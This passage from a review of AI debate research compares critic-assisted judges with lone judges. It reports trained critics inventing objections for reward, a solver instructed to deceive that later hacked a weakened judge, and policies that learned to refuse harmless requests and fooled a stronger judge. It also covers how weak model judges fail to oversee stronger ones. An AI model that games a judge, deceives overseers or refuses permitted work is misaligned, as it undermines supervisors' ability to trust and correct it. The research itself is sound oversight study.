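The third gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. The critic was better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones only in the three successful pairings, where the judge also checked the critic's claims. The judge became less careful when a critic was present. The share of gpt-oss-20b's correct verdicts in which it had done its own checking fell from between 67% and 82% to between 16% and 31%.

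*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues' shorter account of the work, describes a case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. It accepted any total of at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that three nodes can't give a total of 3, because the minimum is 5, the judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program. In the second, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when n was 0, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't contain.

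When the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, cutting the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more important error in training because a false positive rewards the policy for bad reasoning, while a false negative mostly withholds reward from good work. Rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. The researchers limit their claims to labelling and warn that better labels don't guarantee a better policy after training.

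### What weak tests can miss

These tests could have misled a developer about the training runs in both directions. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers and rarely invented objections. In training, the critics of Kenton and colleagues and of Wells and colleagues invented objections because they were rewarded for it. A developer who had read only the untrained critiques would have had little reason to impose a word limit, and without one the training run could have collapsed. The incentives also differed, since the critics in the labelling test were free to agree with the solver, whereas the trained critics received more reward whenever the solver lost.

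The benefits of a debate format may also appear only during training. Rebuttals added nothing in the labelling test, but they slowed the judge's decline when Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge. Similarly, a critic may meet the requirement to classify answers better than the judge only after some training. At the start of the main experiment, the policy solved slightly fewer problems than the normal judge, so an initial check might well have found no advantage and led to a decision against debate. The policy then improved while the judge stayed the same. This is partly a guess, because Kenton and colleagues report how well the initial policy solved problems, not how well it classified solutions.

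A prompt can also produce a harm that training removes. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to deceive the judge with a convincing wrong answer. Accuracy began much lower than usual, but training raised it to about the same peak as with normal instructions. They suggest that the solver could win more easily by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. In the baseline with the weakened judge, however, the policy spent about a fifth of the run unlearning the instruction and then began to hack the judge anyway.

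Arcadia's researchers describe a positive result with best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. They seem right that it isn't sufficient, but it may not be necessary, because a policy and a critic that improve together can reach exchanges that neither could produce at the start. A failed test is a reason to doubt a debate format, but it isn't enough to rule the format out if the critic was untrained.

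### Models in place of human supervisors

A small model judging a larger one stands in for people overseeing systems more capable than they are. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data, whereas people and a superhuman AI would not. Human oversight could therefore fail in different ways. Mathematics also has definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on questions that involve values or ambiguous evidence.

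People and models respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technological questions. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while an exchange with a single advocate didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

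The people had much more room to improve, because the study deliberately included many who started with a false belief about the topic. Each question had two options, so even 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The study also involved no training. It is good evidence that a model judge can't be assumed to respond to debate as a person would, but it doesn't show that people would withstand a policy trained to persuade them.

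Kenton and colleagues reply that the comparison with people may matter less if earlier models do most of the judging. In their post, they expect people to design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules, rather than grade each output. For tasks without clear answers, they suggest approximating the truth with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. But the policies that learned to refuse harmless requests also fooled a stronger judge that had supplied none of their reward, so people would still need to read some outputs.
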